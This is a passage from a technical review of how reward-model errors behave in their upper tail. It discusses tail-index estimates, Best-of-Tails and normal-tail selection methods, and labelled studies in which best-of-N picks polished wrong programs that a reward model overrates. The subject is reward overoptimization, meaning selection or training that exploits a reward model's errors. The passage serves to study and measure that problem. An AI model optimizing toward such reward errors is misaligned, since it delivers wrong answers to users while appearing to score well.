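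The same proposition cannot explain the estimates of 0.9 to 1.2, although Zhou attributes them to it as well, because an upper limit pushes ξ down. The formula for ξ_S explains them better. Qwen's average toxicity in the pilot was about 0.003, and its worst tenth averaged about 0.02, so most scores above the 95% threshold were far below 0.5. In that range the probability nearly equals the odds, so an exponential tail in the log-odds looks like a power law in the scores.

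On the log-odds scale, all four estimates are compatible with a normal distribution, which would give about −0.09 at the top 1%. The relevant scale depends on what the developer uses as the reward. If the reward is the probability, it cannot exceed 1, and its average can rise by at most √(KL/2). If the reward is the log-odds, the light tail in the right-hand columns applies. Scores from Bradley-Terry reward models are already on a log-odds scale, so, as Zhou notes, the ceiling problem does not affect the measurements on Starling and Pythia.

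Converting probabilities back to log-odds works only if the software has kept enough digits. In the bfloat16 format, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to exactly 1, so all log-odds above about 6.2 become indistinguishable. Saving the classifier's raw output before converting it to a probability is safer.

### A result at one threshold

The third false positive appeared after the change to log-odds. Zhou compared all six pairs of models at thresholds of 95%, 96%, 97%, 98% and 99%. One of the 30 comparisons met every requirement except the last, threshold stability. In that comparison, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 at the 97% threshold. Across thresholds from 70% to 98.5%, each model's estimates had a standard deviation between 0.11 and 0.19, although part of that variation must come from low thresholds where the generalized Pareto law is a poor approximation.

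Nobody knows whether this result is false. With about 900 exceedances per model, 0.139 is roughly 3.1 standard errors, which gives a p-value of about 0.002. Multiplying by the 30 comparisons gives about 0.05, which is borderline. The stability condition is also strict at this sample size, since about half of all pairs would fail it by chance even if both distributions followed the law exactly. Zhou writes that Qwen's estimate moved by more than 0.05 at both neighboring thresholds, but the reported values are 0.008 at 97% and −0.004 at 99%, so only the 95% threshold can have caused the rejection. Still, a difference that appears at one threshold out of five is not enough to report as a finding.

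### What the negative result is worth

Zhou based the final result on the 99% threshold, the only one at which the generalized Pareto distribution fitted all four models. Only Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B had similar enough means and worst 10% of scores to be compared. Their tail estimates differed by 0.095, just short of the required 0.10, and their intervals overlapped. Halving or doubling the tolerances for similarity changed which pairs could be compared, but still no pair passed.

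This verdict does not meet the protocol's conditions. The top 1% of 30,000 outputs is 300 exceedances, fewer than the required 500, and the stability condition cannot apply in full because there is no 101% threshold. With 300 exceedances per model, even the ordinary test reaches 80% power only for differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou cautiously interprets the result as a failure to detect a large enough difference in the one suitable pair, not as evidence that no difference exists.

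Zhou also scored the same texts by their average negative log-probability per token under Qwen2.5-3B. This score has no ceiling, but the fit test still rejected the generalized Pareto law for every model at the three thresholds tried. The highest scores belonged to unusual kinds of text, including fragments of web code, template instructions and leftover end markers. Such a mixture need not follow any single tail law at the sampled thresholds, and changing the scale would not fix this. Reward models could have the same problem if their highest scores come from several unrelated kinds of text.

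The study covers one dataset, four language models and two scoring methods, and no theory supports the particular tolerance in the stability condition. Zhou also changed the scale and the main threshold after seeing the data. Those changes made a difference harder to find here, but Zhou acknowledges that a similar series of reasonable-looking choices could produce a positive result elsewhere. Most importantly, the protocol has rejected doubtful claims but has never accepted a real difference in tail shape. The only evidence that any part of it can detect a true difference comes from artificial data.

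### Best-of-Tails and the reversed meaning of "heavy"

Hsu and colleagues use a tail estimate to choose answers. Their method, Best-of-Tails, divides each reward by an assumed maximum so that the result r lies between 0 and 1, and then models the gap below the maximum as

Pr(1 − r ≤ u) ≈ u^(1/κ).

The quantity 1/(1 − r) then has a power-law tail with α = 1/κ, so the Hill estimator applies to it. With K top scores, the estimate is

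κ̂ = (1/K) · Σ log((1 − r₍K+1₎) / (1 − r₍ᵢ₎)), summing over i = 1, …, K.

To convert κ to the usual index, consider a generalized Pareto distribution with negative ξ. Close to its upper limit, the tail function is proportional to the distance from the limit raised to the power −1/ξ. Here that power is 1/κ, so

ξ = −κ.

Hsu and colleagues call a reward heavy-tailed when κ is large. If the formula holds over the whole range, 40% of answers lie within 0.01 of the maximum when κ = 5, 1% when κ = 1, and one in 10^20 when κ = 0.1. Their "heavy" tail therefore means that many answers score just below the maximum, and ξ is strongly negative. Kwa and colleagues use "heavy tail" in their theorems to mean that a few answers score far above all the others, which is impossible with a bounded reward.

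The method takes N answers to a prompt and picks one at random, with a weight that depends on its reward. When κ̂ is small, the weights are close to e^(r/λ), where λ sets how strongly the method favors high scores. When κ̂ is large, they are close to 1 + r/λ. At λ = 0.01, a value from the paper's tests, an answer with a reward of 0.9 is about 22,000 times as likely to be picked as one with 0.8 under the exponential weights, and 1.12 times as likely under the linear ones. The parameter γ = 1 + κ̂/(κ̂ + κ₀), where κ₀ is the median κ̂ across prompts, shifts the weights from exponential at γ = 1 to linear at γ = 2.

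Hsu and colleagues tested this with four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion parameters (OASST, Gemma, Llama and ARMO) on school math, competition math, multiple-choice science questions and open-ended instructions, with N up to 1,024. They report that Best-of-Tails reaches higher true reward than the linear rule and avoids the decline of best-of-N at large N. It beat every alternative on competition math with Mistral-7B and the Gemma reward model, but roughly matched best-of-N on the science questions with the Llama models and the linear rule on school math with the Gemma models.

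The experiments compare Best-of-Tails with best-of-N and the two extreme rules. The natural control would be a fixed rule halfway between the two extremes, with γ = 1.5 for every prompt, because Best-of-Tails uses about that value for a typical prompt. Without that control, the improvement could come entirely from using an intermediate rule rather than from the tail estimates.

### How much a per-prompt estimate can vary

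As evidence that prompts need different rules, Hsu and colleagues plot κ̂ for 500 prompts with 1,024 answers each, and describe the estimates as ranging from light to heavy tails. Each estimate uses the top √N = 32 scores, so its standard error is κ/√32, or about 18% of the true value. If every prompt had κ = 0.1, the pivot in their plot, the 500 estimates would still range from about 0.055 to 0.16. Sampling noise alone could therefore produce a threefold spread, and only a wider one would show that prompts differ.

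An 18% error has little effect on the choice of answer, because it moves γ from 1.50 to about 1.54 or 1.45. With only 50 answers, the method uses about seven scores and the error rises to 38%. The paper argues that about 50 answers are enough to move γ in the right direction, but warns that estimates from fewer than 50 can be noisy.

The assumed maximum is a larger source of uncertainty. Normal rewards have no upper limit, but with 1,024 answers drawn from them, κ̂ still averages about 0.14 if the assumed maximum is five standard deviations above the mean, 0.10 if it is six and 0.05 if it is ten. A value of 0.1 could therefore come from normal rewards and the choice of maximum. Like the ordinary Hill estimate, κ̂ is positive for practically any data, so it always indicates a ceiling and never an exponential or power-law tail.

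The theoretical argument for switching rules also contains a mistake. For large κ, the paper expands the exponential weights in powers of the gap 1 − r, keeps two terms, and concludes that exponential weighting has a distortion penalty of 1/(4λ²κ), or 2,500/κ at λ = 0.01. But the average of (1 − r)^m is about 1/(mκ) for every m, so the omitted terms shrink no faster with κ than the ones kept. Including all the terms gives a penalty of about 2.2/κ, compared with 0.25/κ for linear weights. Exponential weights therefore distort about 9 times as much as linear weights, not 10,000 times. The expansion also holds only for κ well above 1, far from the pivot of 0.1.

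Gui and colleagues contrast Best-of-Tails with their own statistic, which uses only the ranks of the scores, so rescaling the rewards does not change it. Unlike Best-of-Tails, their statistic needs labelled answers.

### Assuming a normal tail for each prompt

Other methods leave the rewards unbounded and assume that each prompt has a normal tail. Li and colleagues predict the best of N rewards from a smaller sample of m by assuming that the top 20% follow a normal curve exactly. They fit the curve to the top 10% to stay clear of the boundary. If M and D are the mean and standard deviation of those top rewards, the estimates are

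σ̂ = D / 0.411 and μ̂ = M − 1.755·σ̂,

because the top tenth of a standard normal distribution has mean 1.755 and standard deviation 0.411. The predicted best reward is μ̂ + σ̂·E(N), where E(N) is the average maximum of N standard normal draws, for example 3.24 for N = 1,000.

The next table shows what this formula predicts for three known distributions, leaving out sampling error.

| True distribution | Predicted best of 1,000 | True average | Predicted best of 1 million | True average |
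|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | 3.2 | 3.2 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Exponential, rate 1 | 6.9 | 7.5 | 10.9 | 14.4 |
| Pareto, α = 5 | 3.8 | 4.6 | 5.8 | 18.5 |

For the best of 1,000, a wrong assumption about the tail causes an error of 8% with exponential rewards and 17% with the power law. For the best of a million, the power-law prediction is less than a third of the true value. A method can therefore work well at ordinary values of N even if its tail assumption is wrong.

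The experiments used very small samples. Li and colleagues generated several 100-token beginnings of an answer, completed each one m times, predicted which had the highest potential and used the rest of the budget to complete that one. m was 20 for a total budget of 100 answers and 65 for a budget of 1,000, so the top 10% contained two to seven rewards. With m = 65, the estimate of σ has a relative error of about 40%, and the predicted best of 1,000 has a standard error of about 0.7σ.

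Even so, the search found higher total rewards than best-of-N. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, with a budget of 1,000, the best rewards added up to 120.2 for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 92.9 for best-of-N. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the totals were 256.0 and 247.1. In a separate test with a budget of 500, choosing by predicted maximum gave 91.2 and choosing by average reward gave 61.5. These totals count reward rather than correct answers, so they do not measure the reward model's errors. They also do not test the normal tail directly, since a rough measure of spread might pick the same beginnings. Li and colleagues do not compare predicted maxima with the maxima they later observed.

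### The Gumbel approximation

*Sample, Don't Search* applies the Gumbel limit to the maximum of its two-component normal mixture for each prompt. For large n, only the component with the larger standard deviation matters. If that component has mean μ, standard deviation σ and weight w, and n′ = nw is its expected number of answers, the best reward is approximately

μ + σ·(√(2 log n′) − (log log n′ + log 4π) / (2√(2 log n′))),

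with random variation of about σ/√(2 log n′). The paper uses this to translate best-of-N into a KL penalty, by choosing the β at which the most likely reward under the optimal penalized policy equals the most likely maximum. For σ = 1 and 64 answers from a single normal component, β is about 0.45. The match covers only the most likely reward. As n grows, the best-of-N rewards become less spread out, while those of the penalized policy keep the same spread.

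The researchers simulated 10,000 maxima of normal draws to check the Gumbel approximation and found good agreement for n of 32 or more. Yano and colleagues similarly reported an average deviation of 3% to 4% for n = 32. Both results describe how quickly normal maxima approach their limit, not whether real rewards are normal. In a mixture, the relevant number is n′, so if the wider component makes up a tenth of the answers, n must be about 320 for the same accuracy.

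Yano and colleagues use a per-prompt normal model to decide when to stop sampling answers. As they sample, they fit two normal components to the scores and treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers. If the other component is wider, they estimate the N at which wrong answers would begin to receive the highest scores, and stop there, but never before 32 answers. On scores from the reward model RAMO-Llama3.1-8B, this gave higher accuracy than best-of-N with fewer samples on the datasets where best-of-N eventually declined. It brought no improvement where accuracy kept rising. This suggests that the fitted components contain useful information about larger samples, but stopping early helps whenever accuracy is about to fall, even if the estimated N is rough.

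Jones and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They compared their predictions with larger real samples, but they extrapolated across prompts, and the quantity they predicted was not a reward. Testing the model on the rewards of a single prompt would be simple. Yano and colleagues have 10,000 scored answers for each problem, so one could fit the model to the first 64 and compare the predicted maximum with the real one. None of these papers reports that comparison.

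## Measuring the error itself with labelled answers

For some tasks, such as math problems with known results and code with tests, a program can check whether an answer is right. True utility V is then 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and researchers can compare it with the reward. Gui and colleagues did this for 17 reward models. Since reward models are trained to predict human approval, a high reward for a wrong answer that people like counts as an error here, even if the model predicted their preference perfectly.

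### Correctness by rank

The method uses only the ranks of the scores. For each prompt, sort the answers by score, then average correctness at each rank over all prompts. The result estimates g(u), the average utility of answers at reward quantile u. The tail excess is the average of g over the top part of the ranking, from quantile τ upward, minus the average over all answers:

tail excess = (1/(1 − τ)) · ∫ g(u) du − E[V], integrating from u = τ to 1.

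Suppose 60% of all answers are correct, but only 55% of those in the top eighth by score are. The tail excess is then −5 percentage points, and a random pick from the top eighth is less likely to be correct than one from the whole pool.

The curve g also determines what one more sample is worth. If we already have N answers, the next one matters only if it outscores the current best, and the change in utility is then the rise or fall of g between their two quantiles. Averaging over all cases gives

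A(N + 1) − A(N) = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dg(u).

The weight u^N(1 − u) is the probability that the current best answer lies below quantile u and the new answer above it. It peaks at u = N/(N + 1), so the effect of adding a ninth answer depends mostly on g near the 89th percentile, and the effect of adding a hundredth depends mostly on g near the 99th. Gui and colleagues prove that A(N) cannot have more turning points than g. If g rises and then falls, a developer can stop at the first N where another answer no longer helps.

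A positive tail excess does not rule out a decline. If correctness rises to a peak and then falls only part of the way back, the top answers are still better than average.

### Three classes of error tail

Suppose the error X is independent of V and has density f. A correct answer with reward s has an error of s − 1, and a wrong answer with the same reward has an error of s. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer with reward s is correct are

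(base odds) · f(s − 1)/f(s).

A high reward is therefore evidence of correctness only if an error of s − 1 is noticeably more common than an error of s. The logarithm of f(s − 1)/f(s) is the drop in log f between those two points. If the slope of −log f approaches a limit λ, the odds approach the base odds times e^λ. The logarithm of the tail function has the same limiting steepness, so the log-survival plot also falls at a rate of λ at its far right end.

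Gui and colleagues show that, for any bounded utility V, the average utility of the highest-scoring answers tends to E[V·e^(λV)]/E[e^(λV)]. This limit equals the base average when λ = 0 and approaches the best attainable value as λ grows. The table shows the probability that an answer with reward s is correct when half of all answers are correct. The errors in the first three rows have a standard deviation of 1.

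| Error | λ | s = 1 | s = 2 | s = 3 | s = 5 | s = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | infinite | 62% | 82% | 92% | 99% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Laplace | 1.41 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees | 0 | 80% | 86% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 50% |
| Normal, standard deviation 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for wrong ones | – | 65% | 69% | 60% | 12% | near 0% | 0% |

The logistic distribution behaves like the Laplace. The lognormal and the stretched exponential have λ = 0, like the Student-t. So λ, unlike the tail index, distinguishes the lognormal from the normal. But λ is also a limit, and at low rewards the Student-t row looks better than the normal one.

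Even with normal error, the share of wrong answers among those selected shrinks more slowly than any power of N. Only about one answer in 60,000 has a reward above 5 with normal error, compared with about one in 400 with the Student-t error.

### Reading the slope from wrong answers

Every wrong answer has V = 0, so under this model its score equals its error. The steepness of the log-survival plot of these scores therefore approaches λ. At any threshold, the steepness is roughly one divided by the average amount by which scores above the threshold exceed it. The plot for all answers approaches the same steepness, because V adds at most 1, but at moderate rewards the scores mix two shifted copies of the error distribution, which can hide this limit.

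On a real reward model's scale, the typical gap between correct and wrong answers is Δ instead of 1, so the odds are multiplied by e^(λΔ). The slope λ also depends on the scale, and exponentiating the scores can change it from infinity to zero. The formula no longer applies after such a change, because the error then depends on V. Plotting the scores of correct answers too is therefore a useful check that they follow the same curve shifted to the right. If they don't, the odds still equal the base odds times the ratio of the two score densities at s, and no order-preserving change of scale affects that ratio.

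Gui and colleagues recommend the log-survival plot but do not report a slope for any real reward model. The closest evidence comes from Yano and colleagues, who fitted whole distributions to the scores of wrong answers to math problems. For the Skywork reward model based on Qwen3-8B, a normal distribution passed their test on 9% of problems and a Laplace distribution on 2%. The Laplace may have failed because of its sharp central peak, so we cannot tell from these results which class the tail belongs to.

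### When wrong answers have the wider errors

The last row of the table shows an exception that Gui and colleagues prove in general. Suppose the error is normal with a standard deviation σ(v) that depends on utility v. The log density of a high reward s is then

−s²/(2σ(v)²) + s·v/σ(v)² + terms that do not grow with s.

For large s the first term dominates, and it depends on utility only through σ. The highest rewards therefore come from the answers with the widest errors, regardless of their utility. If these are the worst answers, best-of-N eventually does worse than random choice, as it did in the simulations with planted errors of this kind. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) has a similar result for two classes of answers whose errors have normal tails of different widths. A fixed gap in reward between the classes does not change which class supplies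 the highest rewards in the limit.

In 71% of the cases that Yano and colleagues examined, scores for correct answers had a higher average and a smaller variance than scores for wrong ones. For Llama-3-8B's answers to school math problems, scores from the Skywork model based on Qwen3-8B had a variance of 2.2 for correct answers and 7.5 for wrong ones. If the error were independent of correctness, the two variances would be equal.

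However, a larger variance does harm only if it comes from the upper tail. Here the wrong answers' scores are skewed to the left, so much of their extra variance comes from very low scores. If both groups were normal with the reported means and variances, wrong answers would start to outscore correct ones at an N of about 125. Yet with this reward model, average accuracy over all of the paper's math and coding problems rose from 33.5% at N = 32 to 39.5% at N = 8,192, and it also rose with three other reward models. These averages can hide individual problems on which accuracy fell, but they suggest that the 71% greatly overstates how often wrong answers come to outscore correct ones as N grows.

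### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

For their main test on real data, Gui and colleagues used PPE, a public benchmark with 32 answers to each prompt. The answers come from four language models (Llama-3-8B, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-4o mini). The benchmark has five tasks, each with just over 500 prompts: competition math, graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, Python programming and following precise instructions. They computed the tail excess for 13 learned reward models on every task, using the top four of the 32 answers to each prompt.

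Of the 65 combinations, 59 had a positive tail excess. The six negative ones were all in Python programming. In the table, rank accuracy is the share of correct-wrong answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The last column shows how much correctness falls from the best N to N = 32.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best N | Loss by N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
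| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Eurus-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |

Only Eurus shows the classic pattern of a rise followed by a statistically supported fall (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0 points). For the first four reward models in the table, a single random answer was better than any amount of selection, although the evidence for InternLM2-1.8B is weak after correcting for multiple tests.

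These four have a rank accuracy below one half, so their errors are not confined to the tail. Their scores also rule out X being independent of V. If it were, the difference between two errors would be symmetric around zero, and the correct answer's higher V would give it an advantage, so it would win at least half of the comparisons. Starling's correct programs won only 39%.

The highest-scoring wrong programs looked polished and ordinary, unlike the gibberish that adversarial searches find. They were about 13% longer than other wrong programs, with three more lines, and were slightly more likely to be valid Python, define the requested function and explain it. They were also less likely to repeat examples or assertions. These correlations don't show which features the reward models responded to.

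The results also depended on which language model wrote the code. Eurus had a tail excess of +13.0 points on Llama-3-8B's programs and −12.7 on Claude 3 Haiku's. The other five reward models in the table also had a positive excess for some language models and a negative one for others. This is direct evidence that the error distribution depends on both the reward model and the base policy.

### The same Starling model

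The Starling model that failed on code is the same one whose sampled rewards looked light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues link to Starling-RM-7B-alpha, and Gui and colleagues list a reward model with the same name.

The two results are compatible. The light tail was in scores of Llama's short texts, and nobody has published a tail estimate for Starling's scores on the Python programs. The failure also doesn't require a heavy tail, because a reward model that usually prefers wrong programs will select wrong programs whatever its tail looks like. On the other four tasks, Starling had a positive tail excess. The code result still weakens the argument that light-tailed rewards imply harmless errors, because Starling's errors on code are clearly not independent of utility.

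### Mathematics with 256 answers per problem

Gui and colleagues also built larger pools, with 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B to each of 500 competition problems and 1,319 school problems. Four newer reward models scored the answers. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight curves had a statistically supported downturn. Seven peaked at N between 12 and 160, but the later losses were at most 0.7 points and could be chance. Most of these curves are therefore better described as flat than as rising.

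The one clear failure occurred when the reward model Tulu-3 8B scored answers without the question. On the competition problems, it then did best at N = 4 and had lost 6.0 points by N = 256 (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). Its tail excess in the top 1% fell from +5.4 to −3.1 points.

The missing question did not fully explain the failure. In the failing condition, the researchers had also submitted the answer as if the user had written it. When they kept the normal chat format and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the tail excess returned to +4.9 points. When they used questions from other problems, it was +2.3 points, and the data again did not support a downturn. The input format can change which answers get the highest scores, even when the answers are identical.

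The top 1% of 256 answers is only two or three answers per problem. The sampling settings also excluded the least likely tokens at each step, so unusual text is rarer in these pools than it would be in samples from the unrestricted base policy.

### Which statistics predicted the failures

To test whether a measurement could prevent failures, Gui and colleagues split the prompts for each combination in half. They used one half to compute the tail excess and, if it was negative, to choose a lower N. They then checked on the other half whether that N beat best-of-32. Repeating this with the halves swapped gave 130 tests in total, and in nine of them the N chosen on one half clearly improved correctness on the other. Eight of the nine were in Python programming.

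The next table shows how well three statistics identified those nine tests. The AUC is the probability that a statistic assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen test with an improvement than to one without, so random guessing gives 0.5.

| Statistic | Needs labels | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | yes | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Rank accuracy | yes | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
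| Spread of the top scores | no | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The spread of the scores did no better than guessing. It is cruder than the tail index ξ, which nobody has tested in the same way, but there is reason to expect every label-free statistic to have the same weakness. If we swapped the labels of correct and wrong answers, every score would stay the same but the tail excess would change sign. No function of the scores alone can detect this swap, including the estimate that Hsu and colleagues use in Best-of-Tails. Such a statistic could work only if the shape of the score distribution happened to be associated with errors in practice.

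The tail excess did not clearly beat rank accuracy. The interval for the difference of 0.012 includes zero, and the nine positive tests may come from as few as five combinations. The tail excess is designed for reward models that rank well overall but fail among their highest scores. This benchmark does not test that case, because the reward models that failed among their highest scores also ranked poorly overall.

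Lowering N when the tail excess was negative raised correctness by an average of 9.2 points on the six failing combinations. Choosing an answer at random, with weights that favored higher ranks and were tuned on the same labels, did equally well.

The pool size of 32 limits all these results. The top four answers of 32 mostly reflect what best-of-8 would select. More prompts would make the estimate for each rank more precise but would not reach beyond the top 1/32 for any prompt. No pool can rule out a failure at an N larger than its size. The labels are also a limit, because a program with a rounding bug and one that deletes the user's files both get V = 0, so this method cannot detect rare disasters.

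### Errors on text that the policy rarely writes

Labelled pools measure errors on what the base policy writes, which is what best-of-N needs. Reinforcement learning weights errors differently. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied policy gradient training, in which each step changes the probabilities of outputs according to their rewards. In a simplified model with one prompt, they compared training on a flawed reward with training on the true one. If the rewards differ only on a set of outputs that the initial policy rarely produces, the two policies stay within a distance ε of each other up to training time T, provided that the initial probability of the set is at most

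2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where Δ is here the largest error and B the largest length of the vectors that represent the outputs.

This holds even with exact gradients, so it does not depend on the rare outputs being missing from samples. But the permitted probability shrinks very quickly as T grows. For ε = 0.01, Δ = 2 and B = 1, it falls from about 5 × 10^−7 at T = 1 to about 2 × 10^−24 at T = 5. The theorem therefore covers early training but not the later stage, when a policy may have moved toward text that was once rare. It also assumes rewards between −1 and 1, which excludes heavy tails.

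Shang and colleagues show that some reward errors can help training. If the policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, training can get stuck on the mediocre ones, and a reward that wrongly scores them low can speed up progress. The tail excess would not measure this benefit, because it is calculated only from the top-ranked answers.

### Proxy reward minus gold reward

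Most tasks have no answer key, so researchers often use a stronger "gold" reward model in place of V and train weaker "proxy" models on its judgments. The error on each text is then the proxy score minus the gold score. Researchers could fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest differences, but no published study appears to have done this.

Suitable data exist. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 prompts, over a million in total. The paper reports average gold reward after selection. The best attainable gain grew roughly like √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data. These averages don't show how the errors are distributed.

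The top 1% of differences for each prompt would contain 82 exceedances. For ξ near zero, the standard error of its estimate would be about 0.11 per prompt and about 0.01 for the average over all 128 prompts. Estimating ξ separately for each prompt would also avoid the false heavy tails that pooling prompts can create.

The two scores must be in the same unit before one is subtracted from the other. In one version of the experiment, the researchers drew each preference label at random from the Bradley-Terry model with the gold scores. A proxy trained on those labels should have the same unit as the gold model. Its scores may differ from the gold scores by an arbitrary constant for each prompt, but this does not affect the excesses. In the version without noise, the answer with the higher gold score always wins, so the labels do not determine the unit. Once the proxy orders all pairs correctly,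 doubling every proxy score would lower the training loss.

The gold model also makes errors. If both models overrate the same text, their errors cancel in the difference between their scores, so the difference could have a lighter tail than the proxy's true error. If only the gold model misjudges a text, the difference looks like a proxy error. Someone would have to read the texts with the largest differences to tell which model was wrong.
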